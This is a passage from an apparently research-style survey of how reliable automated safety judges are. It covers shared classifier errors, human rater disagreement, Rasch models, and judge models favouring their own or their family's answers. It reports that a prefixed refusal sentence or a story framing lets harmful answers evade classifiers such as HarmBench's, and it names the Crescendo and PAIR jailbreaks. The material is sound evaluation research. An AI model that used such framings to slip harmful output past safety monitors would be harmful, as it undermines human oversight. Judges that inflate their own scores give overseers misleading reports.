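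They also measured the fourth classifier's accuracy on answers that the other three all got wrong. It dropped steeply, in one case to 17 per cent, whereas it would have stayed the same if the classifiers' errors were independent. Some of these errors may be the human labeller's, because one wrong label makes every classifier that judged the answer correctly look mistaken.

The original HarmBench paper already contained a sign of shared errors. Mazeika and colleagues supplied a second classifier for researchers who need one while developing an attack, so that nobody would optimise against the official one. They built it on a different model, Mistral 7B, but trained it on half of the official classifier's training data. On the validation set, the second classifier made 51 errors and the official one made 41. Both misjudged the same 26 answers. (The paper also gives the second classifier's agreement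 as 88.6 per cent, which would mean about 68 errors.) They conclude that the two classifiers are distinct enough to serve as a check on each other, but if the errors were independent, only three or four would coincide. Some answers are hard for any classifier, but both classifiers also learned from GPT-4's labels and may have inherited its mistakes.

This weakens the case for majority votes such as the one in RAG-Safety-Bench, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the classifiers make. Disagreement between classifiers is more useful, since evaluators can use it to choose which answers people should read. But people should also read some of the answers on which all the classifiers agree, or evaluators will miss the mistakes that the classifiers share.

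As a partial remedy, Schwinn and colleagues propose restricting evaluations to the 41 requests on which the classifiers were most accurate. This raises average accuracy to 70 per cent, still far below 0.9. Some of that gain is automatic, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. The restriction also removes harms that are hard to recognise, and a model could be dangerous in those areas.

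### Agreement for the wrong reason

A judge can agree with people by detecting something that usually accompanies safe answers. Suppose 80 per cent of the safe answers in a validation set begin with an apology and only 5 per cent of the harmful ones do. If the set is half safe and half harmful, a judge that labels every apologetic answer safe and all others harmful will agree with people on 87.5 per cent of it. That judge would be useless for target models that refuse without apologising, or that apologise and then comply.

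Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges for such habits by asking them which of two answers was safer, with ties allowed. In one test the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference (wins minus losses) of 97 per cent. Most of the other judges also preferred it, but Command R had a net preference of 49 per cent against it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

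The effect was smaller when the answers came from two different models, as they would in a real comparison. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers still changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, enough to reverse a close ranking. Length mattered much less than many researchers assume. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had answers rewritten to be longer without changing their meaning, win rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Earlier studies found a preference for longer answers, but those answers often also contained more information.

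Agreement with people did not reveal which judges had this weakness. Agreement ranged from 62 to 71 per cent. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same developer, but they were not consistently less sensitive to apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also formed panels of judges that decided by majority vote. The best panel combined three judges, some with opposite biases, and was more robust than most single judges, though apologies still influenced it.

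Gao found the same weakness in judges that label one answer at a time. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed 39 to 88 per cent of the prompted judges' correct flags to "safe", but only 0.4 per cent of the HarmBench classifier's. The classifier's developers had already tested it on answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and it was right on 96 per cent of them. The refusal sentence also misled one of Gao's two human annotators on two answers.

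A classifier that isn't misled by apologies can still be misled by changes in style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe human-labelled answers as bullet points, as news and as stories. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99 per cent of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 83 of the 100 original answers and missed 6 of the 50 harmful ones. When the answers were rewritten as stories, it missed 18 harmful ones, which raised its false-negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36.

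The sample is small, but 12 additional misses among the same 50 answers are unlikely to be due to chance. The effect varied by classifier. LlamaGuard missed 2 of the original answers and 1 of the story versions, while WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6 and ShieldGemma's from 25 to 35. Bullet points made little difference to any of them.

A change of this size could make one target model look safer than another when the two differ only in writing style. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 30 per cent of the time, but one writes in a narrative style. At the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, the HarmBench classifier would flag 42 per cent of the plain model's answers and 29 per cent of the narrative model's. Validating the classifier only on plain answers would not reveal this difference.

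Judges can also appear to follow an evaluator's policy when the policy merely coincides with their training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges with and without a standard definition of safety and found that accuracy barely changed. They then tried two altered definitions. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and the other treated even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On 779 examples in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15 per cent of their verdicts but changed only about 5 per cent.

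Most of the judges followed instructions correctly when the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, though some, including the Claude models, made many errors on texts that were harmful in the usual sense but had nothing to do with sport. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges adapted more than twice as well. This suggests that the words "safe" and "unsafe" trigger a boundary that the judges learned in training. The judges that adapted well were not reliably the most accurate, so a high agreement score does not indicate how well a judge will handle a new policy.

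Evaluators with unusual rules are most at risk. For example, MLCommons normally passes wrong medical advice if it comes with a disclaimer. A judge might fail to apply this rule without losing much overall agreement, because most answers don't depend on it. Evaluators can check for this by having people label examples where their policy and a standard one lead to different verdicts, and reporting the judge's agreement on those examples separately. They can also run the judge without the policy. If its verdicts on these examples stay the same, it was not applying the policy.

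## When human raters disagree with each other

People who label the same answers often disagree, and when they do, a classifier that agrees with one of them must disagree with another. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *MHSafeEval*, which tested how language models behave as mental health counsellors. GPT-4o-mini played the clients and rated the severity of harms in the counsellors' replies, such as blaming or gaslighting, from 1 to 5. Any score of 2 or more counted as harmful. Two experts then labelled 100 of the dialogues as harmful, not harmful or neutral, without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores. A neutral label removed the dialogue from the comparison.

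The judge agreed with one expert on 87 per cent of dialogues and with the other on 80 per cent, but κ was only 0.33 and 0.39. The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall the paper reports.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a verdict | 91 | 90 |
| Expert says harmful | 82 | 67 |
| Judge says harmful | 80 | 77 |
| Both say harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Both say not harmful | 4 | 9 |
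| Raw agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80.4% | 67.4% |
| κ | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Expert A and the judge both labelled about nine in ten dialogues harmful, so they would have agreed on 80 per cent by chance. A judge that labelled every dialogue harmful would have agreed with Expert A on 90 per cent, more than GPT-4o-mini did. This is the prevalence problem in reverse, because the harmless dialogues are the rare ones. The judge identified only 4 of the 9 dialogues that Expert A considered harmless, and 9 of the 23 that Expert B considered harmless. To reach a κ of 0.9 with Expert A, it could have disagreed on only one of the 91 dialogues.

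The judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and possibly better, so these results do not show that it did worse than a person would have. Both experts gave a verdict on 86 dialogues, and both called 62 of them harmful. The paper does not report κ between the experts, but its counts imply that they agreed on at most 81 per cent of these dialogues, with a κ of at most 0.41. The 14 dialogues on which at least one expert was neutral were probably among the hardest, so all these figures may be too high.

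The experts' disagreement also affects how harmful the counsellors appear. Both experts judged 72 per cent of the 86 dialogues harmful, but the share rises to at least 91 per cent if one expert's judgement is enough.

### How well people agree on other tasks

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that accept images, audio and video as well as text. Its judge, GPT-5.2, sorted answers into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Wang and colleagues labelled 140 of these answers themselves, and measured human agreement on 50 answers with two human labels each. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them.

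The first row of the table comes from the accuracy check by Indira Saravanan and Fraser.

| Task | κ among people | κ between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a reference answer | 0.94 | 0.90 and 0.92 |
| Any compliance or refusal (Wang and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Full compliance or anything less (Wang and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.61 |
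| Harm in counselling (Lee and colleagues) | at most 0.41 | 0.33 and 0.39 |

Judges do well where people do well, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task. Whether the judge or the people score higher within a row means less. In MUSE, the judge scores higher than people at recognising full compliance, but the two figures come from different samples, so Wang and colleagues do not rank them. The human κ of 0.56 is based on only 50 answers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

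### What makes a category hard

Some common kinds of answer fall on the boundary between two labels. GPT-5.2 labelled 50 of the 140 answers in MUSE as full compliance, and people agreed on only 29 of them. Wang and colleagues say most of the remaining uncertainty is at the boundary with partial compliance, where an answer gives incomplete but usable help.

The distinction between full and partial compliance affects the success rates of some attacks far more than others. Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates, obtained full compliance in 28.5 per cent of runs and full or partial compliance in 72.6 per cent. For PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single prompt, the rates were 74.8 and 92.9 per cent. PAIR therefore looks 2.6 times as successful as Crescendo if only full compliance counts, and 1.3 times as successful if partial compliance counts too. Wang and colleagues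 report both rates but rely mainly on the broader one, which doesn't change when raters disagree about whether help was full or partial.

People also find it hard to recognise harm in what a speaker leaves out. In MHSafeEval, the experts agreed least about counsellors who enable a harm that the client has started. In one example, a client prefers herbal supplements to prescribed medication, calling them "just as effective as antidepressants". The counsellor replies that some people do prefer natural approaches. The experts thought this reply serious because the client could take it as approval for stopping the medication, even though nothing in it is false or hostile.

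The severity threshold increased disagreement among raters because it divides harmful from harmless at the mildest level of harm. Lee and colleagues count a severity of 2 as a clinically significant failure, but their instructions to the judge describe the same score as "Minimal Concern".

Unclear instructions can lower agreement even when raters see an answer the same way. IndicSafe counts an appropriate refusal as safe but also has a separate label for refusals. Under its guidelines, annotators should choose "ambiguous" when they are unsure, but "unsafe" when an answer feels 60/40 unsafe. Two annotators could follow these rules and still label the same answer differently. The judge's prompt has the same overlap between "safe" and "refusal" but lacks the 60/40 rule.

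GPT-4o agreed with the annotators most on harmful instructions (κ = 0.71) and health misinformation (0.70), and least on conspiracy theories (0.59) and deliberately tricky prompts (0.56). Raters can check whether an answer contains working instructions, but an answer about a conspiracy theory is harder to judge when it repeats the theory, hedges and rejects it all at once. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", κ rose to as much as 0.71 on conspiracy theories but only to 0.61 on tricky prompts.

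Agreement by language ranged from 0.57 for Nepali to 0.69 for Hindi. This is weak evidence that the judge handles some languages better than others, because with about 250 answers per language, sampling error alone would produce a range about this wide. There were also only 18 annotators for 12 languages, so an unusually strict Nepali annotator would lower agreement just as a judge that handles Nepali badly would.

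An evaluator can also leave out a hard category. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts in Arabic, follows the MLCommons hazard list but omits specialised advice, because automated classifiers can't reliably detect whether an answer carries an adequate disclaimer. This keeps unreliable labels out of the benchmark, but it also means the benchmark doesn't measure bad medical and legal advice.

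### Separating strict raters from harmful answers

When one rater flags more answers than another, the first may be stricter or may have received worse answers. Educational testing has the same problem with examiners, and its usual solution is a Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a rater who either flags a conversation or passes it, a simple version is

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = harm + severity

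where P is the probability that this rater flags this conversation, harm describes how strongly the conversation attracts flags from everyone, and severity describes how readily the rater flags anything. If several raters judge the same conversations, the differences between them reveal their severity. If one rater judges several conversations, the differences between those reveal their harm. The model estimates both together, with the average severity set to zero.

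In MHSafeEval, Expert A called 82 dialogues harmful and 9 harmless, which gives log-odds of 2.2 for a harmful label. Expert B called 67 harmful and 23 harmless, which gives 1.1. If that gap of 1.1 is the difference in their severity, Expert A would flag a dialogue about three times in four when Expert B would flag it half the time. Models differ in severity too. Before choosing a judge, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 on 190 answers. The two models disagreed about full compliance on 14 answers, all of which GPT-4o labeled as full compliance.

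Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a Rasch model with several factors to separate the quality of an output from the habits of its rater. Besides severity, they discuss centrality, the habit of giving scores near the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad outputs look more alike than they are.

*Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of model to 36,400 safety ratings of conversations with AI systems. Asian raters had a detection rate of 39.1 per cent, and white raters 28.7 per cent. The differences between raters also depended on the content, so a single severity score per rater doesn't fully describe these differences.

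The word "detection" suggests that the conversations were unsafe, which a Rasch model can't establish. The model measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so if the whole panel is too lenient, that leniency becomes the baseline. The number of ratings can also make results about groups look more certain than they are. That number matches a part of the DICES dataset in which 104 people each rated the same 350 conversations. If that was the source, each of the larger racial groups had only about 20 raters. If individual detection rates within a group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 10.4-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points.

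Niu and colleagues also simulated panels of different sizes. Diverse panels of 8 to 10 people had a reliability of at least 70 per cent, while smaller panels of similar people had 62 per cent, and they recommend the larger, diverse kind. This comparison changes size and diversity together, and size alone may explain much of it. In classical test theory, a panel of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

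where r is the reliability of one rater. A reliability of 0.70 with 8 to 10 raters implies that r is about 0.2. At that value, six or seven raters would already reach 0.62, whatever their backgrounds. Three raters, the number behind the majority labels in AILuminate and HarmBench, would reach only 0.43, and it would take about 36 to reach 0.9.

### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

Noisy labels limit the score a classifier can achieve, but that limit is not equal to the agreement between two people. Many evaluators assume it is, and conclude that if two experts reach a κ of 0.6, it makes no sense to ask a classifier for 0.9.

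Suppose that half the answers are harmful, that each rater labels a share q of them correctly, and that the raters' errors are independent. The κ between two raters is then (2q − 1)², while the κ between a rater and a perfect classifier is 2q − 1, because only the rater makes errors. A perfect classifier can therefore reach the square root of the κ between raters, which is 0.77 when that κ is 0.6. The limit is higher if evaluators compare the classifier with a majority vote, because some of the raters' errors cancel out.

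| κ between two people | One person against a majority of three others | Perfect classifier against one person | Perfect classifier against a majority of three | Perfect classifier against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

Opponents of the ceiling can also point to existing automated judges that agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, where judges checked answers against a reference, four had a κ more than one standard deviation above the human average. The paper interprets this cautiously, because a judge could score this high either by being more reliable than a person or by reducing a subtle judgement to a simple rule.

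The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for judgments of harm. Expert A and Expert B disagreed partly because one was consistently stricter, not only because they made different mistakes. If three raters rank answers in the same order of harm and differ only in where they draw the line, the majority vote always matches the rater with the middle threshold. Adding raters gives a better estimate of the panel's middle threshold, but it can't show that this threshold is the right one.

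A classifier's score can exceed the level of agreement between human raters, so the usual argument for lowering the 0.9 threshold fails. But when raters disagree because they apply different standards, a classifier that outperforms individual raters has become good at predicting one panel's typical verdict, and a different panel could reach a different verdict.

### Keeping the disagreement

Lora Aroyo and colleagues based the DICES dataset, published in 2023, on the view that disagreement about safety is informative. It contains more than 1,300 conversations with a chatbot, each rated by at least 60 people, and records the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. Users get the distribution of verdicts instead of a single correct label, and can see how it differs between groups.

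The argument for this approach is strongest when an answer harms some people more than others. Suppose a panel of ten includes two members of a group that an answer insults in coded language, and only those two recognise the insult. The majority label is "safe" by eight to two, which discards the two judgements an evaluator would most want to know about. A classifier that misses the insult is then scored as agreeing with the panel. A larger panel with the same mix would give the same label with more confidence.

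Evaluators who keep the distribution of human ratings can ask a judge to predict what share of people would object to an answer, then measure how far its predictions are from the observed shares. If people are evenly divided, a prediction of 0.5 is correct by this measure, but it could match a majority label only by luck.

Adjudication assumes the opposite, that disputed cases have an answer which a more careful or authoritative person can find. For SalamahBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 first labelled every prompt, and a person ruled on those where they differed. A second reviewer then checked all the prompts for real potential to cause harm, and a third checked the hazard category. Abdelnasser and colleagues give each prompt one final label, so a user who sees only that label can't tell which prompts were disputed. They acknowledge that in an older Arabic dataset they draw on, whether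 a prompt counts as harmful can depend on the region and community.

Some disagreement is error. In MHSafeEval, a counsellor asks a client who skips classes whether "someone who wants to be a lawyer" should behave like that. The annotators did not at first recognise this as blame. Recording their first reaction as a legitimate perspective would have preserved an oversight that they could probably have corrected through discussion. The same applies when raters misread a policy.

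It seems best to adjudicate when raters can point to something that one of them overlooked, and to keep the distribution of ratings when they still disagree after reading the same facts and the same rule. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model still needs a cut-off, but can choose it deliberately, such as by treating an answer as harmful if a third of any affected group objects, rather than letting it depend on who happened to be on the panel.

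### Standards set relative to people

Some researchers avoid a fixed threshold by asking whether an automated judge behaves like one more human rater. In *Judge's Verdict*, a judge that has passed the correlation threshold counts as human-like if its κ is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. A weakness of this test is that inconsistent human raters make it easier to pass, because they lower the average and widen the accepted range.

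The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, asks whether a model could replace one of the annotators. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and it goes as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside and keep the others as the reference.
2. On each item, check whether the model agrees with the others at least as well as the absent annotator does. If so, the model wins the item. The annotator wins items in the same way, so a tie counts for both.
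3. Test whether the model's share of wins is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The test compares the model with each annotator in turn, so no one has to decide in advance what a good κ is.

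For safety, though, the test has a serious gap when it uses plain matches between labels. If a tenth of the answers are harmful, a model that labels everything safe can lose only on those answers, so it wins at least 90 per cent of the items. Even against an annotator who wins every item, the model has to exceed only 80 per cent after the allowance for experts, so this useless model passes with a reasonable sample. Evaluators can close the gap by running the test separately on answers that the reference annotators call harmful and on those they call safe, with a much smaller allowance for the harmful ones.

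A relative standard also doesn't show whether human raters agree often enough for the task. If two experts disagree on one counselling dialogue in five, an automated judge that disagrees with them equally often may be a fair substitute for an expert, but neither the judge nor an expert is accurate enough to certify that a chatbot harms clients in fewer than one in a hundred conversations.

### A threshold of 0.9 where people reach 0.6

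On a task where human raters agree with each other at κ 0.6, the meaning of a 0.9 threshold depends on where the reference label comes from. If it comes from one rater and the raters' errors are independent, even a perfect classifier would score only 0.77 and fail. A classifier that does score 0.9 may have learned that rater's habits in training, or the rater may have seen the classifier's labels before rating.

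A classifier can pass against the majority vote of three raters only if it is right on more than 98 per cent of answers. With five raters, about 96 per cent is enough. An evaluator who wants to use the threshold on a disputed category therefore needs more raters per answer, not only more answers.

It also helps to report agreement separately for answers on which the raters were unanimous. In the same example, all three raters would agree on about 70 per cent of the answers, and nearly all of those labels would be right. A κ of 0.9 is a reasonable threshold for these answers, because a classifier that contradicts a unanimous panel is almost certainly wrong. On the other 30 per cent, either the classifier or the panel may be wrong when they disagree. The evaluator learns more there from the share of raters who objected to the answer. Leaving those answers out would make almost any classifier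 look better, so the evaluator has to report how many there were.

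## Do judges favour models of their own family?

In DailySafe, Claude Opus 5.5 judged both its own conversations and those of other models, and its safety score was slightly better than GPT-6 Sol's. The scores alone can't show whether the judge was too lenient on its own conversations or they really were slightly safer.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of other models from the judge's developer or model line. To measure either, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge. They have used human ratings, other judges' verdicts on the same answers, and programs that check answers. Nearly all of this research concerns how good answers are, not whether they are harmful.

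### Human ratings as the standard

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and "gold" scores that stand in for their true quality. This keeps a model from looking biased merely because it writes good answers. But a judge that is lenient with every model would also score its own answers above their gold scores, so the test has to include the judge's scores for other models' answers.

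Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with a regression. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on six aspects of quality, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models rated the same answers. The equation for the score that judge j gives an answer is

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ × human score + γⱼ × own + λ × family + η + ε

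- α is a constant shared by all scores.
- δⱼ is the judge's general leniency or strictness.
- βⱼ is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if not, so γⱼ is the judge's self-preference.
- "Family" is 1 if another model of the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 if not, so λ is the family preference, which all judges in a family share.
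- η allows for aspects of quality on which judges generally score higher or lower than people.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the paper's example, βⱼ is 0.8, γⱼ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it, and 0.65 if the judge wrote it itself.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured models of their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects are small, but most average scores lie between 0.90 and 1, so the differences between models are small too. A difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is about as large as the self-preference.

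The human ratings are the weak point. Krippendorff's α between the raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81 per cent of the time. If noisy ratings miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression counts the missing part as bias. For example, if a family's answers are better by 0.04 but the human scores capture only half of that, the other 0.02 looks like family preference. This error would make strong families appear biased and weak models appear self-critical, which is roughly the pattern in the results.

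Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested for this risk. They replaced the human scores with ratings from judges of an uninvolved family and, in a separate test, left out the weakest models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed self-preference, and both families still showed family preference. Noise in the human ratings is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may have inflated it.

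### The same answers, different judges

Another approach is to have several judges grade the same answers, which keeps answer quality constant across judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures family preference alone.

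A family's support from a judge is the average of its results, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Awuni and colleagues split it into parts:

support = average + strength of the family's answers + match between judge and family

Comparing different judges' support for the same family shows whether a judge favours its own, because the family's strength is the same for every judge. Differences in strength between families would distort a comparison of one judge's support for its own family with its support for others.

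| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Own family minus other families, same judge | Own judge minus other judges, same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The uncorrected comparison in the fourth column makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. After the correction, Qwen and Yi have the same family preference. The average lift is 6.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 8.4).

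Part of that lift comes from the other judges. Each judge has a fixed amount of support to give, so a judge that favours its own family gives less to the other families. If all four judges behave alike, each gives its own family about 5 points more than a neutral judge would, and the other judges account for the remaining 1.7.

The order of the answers mattered even more than the family. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55 per cent of cases. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which keeps the effect of order out of the estimate but also hides any family preference in them. The lift was 21 points among verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, though the more consistent judges contributed a larger share of these.

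The lift could still reflect quality, so a regression controlled for each family's strength, the length and style of the answers, and the type of task. With these controls, a family match raised the odds of support by about 35 per cent. Two people also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them. Adding their verdict on the pairs where they agreed hardly changed the effect (a coefficient of 0.382 instead of 0.370). This check is only moderately strong, because the two people agreed at κ = 0.48 and the judges matched their shared verdict just 57 per cent of the time.

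A repeat with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave a nearly identical lift of 6.6 points. But these judges graded the same stored answers as the large ones. If the smaller judges wrote those answers, the repeat measures self-preference as well as family preference.

### Answer Rank Bias in medicine

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to newer models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each of the eight then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer,

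Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge.

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the judge that wrote it places it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places (interval 1.18 to 1.26), and it was positive for all eight judges. Ansari and colleagues calculated two other measures, which give quite different impressions of the same judges.

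| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Own score minus other judges' score (0 to 5 scale) | Competitors ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely ranked its own answers highly, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, but this is weak evidence against self-preference because it can also happen when a judge scores all answers strictly.

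The bias also appeared in 200 simulated consultations, where it ranged from +0.53 to +0.62 places and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. Removing the grading criteria did not reduce it.

A positive Answer Rank Bias means that a judge ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do, but that ranking may be right. The model may have based its answer on correct information that the others lack. The physician review could settle such cases, but it was incomplete when the paper appeared.

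The paper also reports that judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues concede that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't by itself establish a preference for the other model in the family. If the family figure weights all pairings equally, the two averages together imply that judges ranked their own answer about 1.4 places higher, and the other model's about 1.2 places higher, than judges from other families did. Family preference would then be almost as large as self-preference, at least on average across the four families.

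### Image captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied models that handle images as well as text. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers first rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, which removes differences in leniency. They then did the same for the scores each model's captions received, which removes differences in quality.

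All 12 models rated their own captions more favourably than the average judge did. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the second rescaling measures it relative to the disagreement among judges. InternVL2.5 had the highest value, 3.02, and the maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3. It was clearly the most favourable judge of its own captions, but the value doesn't show by how many points.

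The evidence for family preference is more mixed. Four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 ratings, of which 9 were above average. Chance would produce 9 or more about 7 per cent of the time, so this is only suggestive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other despite coming from different developers, so excluding judges from the same family as the model being rated would not remove every preference of this kind.

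### Answers that a program can check

Where a program can determine the right verdict, researchers can tell whether a judge is wrong and not merely in disagreement with others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two such benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with automatic tests. Judges decided whether an answer met each criterion, and Pombal and colleagues looked at the criteria that the answer had actually failed:

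self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that passes 15 per cent of its own failures and 10 per cent of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. For family preference, the numerator covers only the other models in the judge's family.

On LiveCodeBench, 8 of 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20, partly because it almost never passed faulty code from unrelated models. Its verdicts were right on 97 per cent of all criteria, so the large ratio comes from a small number of errors. Gemma 3 12B and 27B and the two larger Qwen 3 models showed no clear self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. They report similar results for family preference. Precise criteria therefore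 don't eliminate self-preference or family preference.

They also examined HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria require judgement. No program can check these criteria, so they treated the majority vote of five judges from different families as the correct verdict. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, but Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90) and the two Llama 4 models (0.80 and 0.71) were harder on themselves than on unrelated models. The majority vote may hide some self-preference, because the voters include a judge from each family.

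In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. More capable models often showed no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes showed more. Asking judges to compare the answers on one aspect at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. But the study counted answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, and the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, so many of the pairs may not have been equal.

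### Different results for the same families

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also found family preference when four judges graded automated agents that handle customer complaints. Each judge gave the largest advantage to its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and by far the weakest for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 had the highest self-preference ratio on both LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, and Llama judges showed no family preference in *Play Favorites*.

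| Judges | Self-preference or family preference | None, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Quality ratings (Spiliopoulou and colleagues), code (Pombal and colleagues), medical rankings (Ansari and colleagues) | GPT-oss-120B on HealthBench (Pombal and colleagues) |
| Claude | Quality ratings (Spiliopoulou and colleagues), code (Pombal and colleagues), medical rankings (Ansari and colleagues) | Haiku 4.5 on HealthBench (Pombal and colleagues) |
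| Llama | Paired answers (Awuni and colleagues), code (Pombal and colleagues), complaints | Quality ratings (Spiliopoulou and colleagues), HealthBench (Pombal and colleagues) |
| Qwen | Paired answers (Awuni and colleagues), medical rankings (Ansari and colleagues), complaints | Larger models on code (Pombal and colleagues) |

Some of these contradictions come from the different measures, and others from different model versions and tasks. An evaluator therefore has to measure family preference for the particular judge and task, rather than look up a figure for the developer and subtract it from a score.

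### Hiding the author's name

Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer did not reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues hid the names in their main test, where they measured the bias of 1.22 places. When they repeated the ranking with names visible on 200 of the questions, the bias was slightly smaller, at 1.15 places compared with 1.24 with names hidden (a difference of 0.09, interval 0.04 to 0.15).

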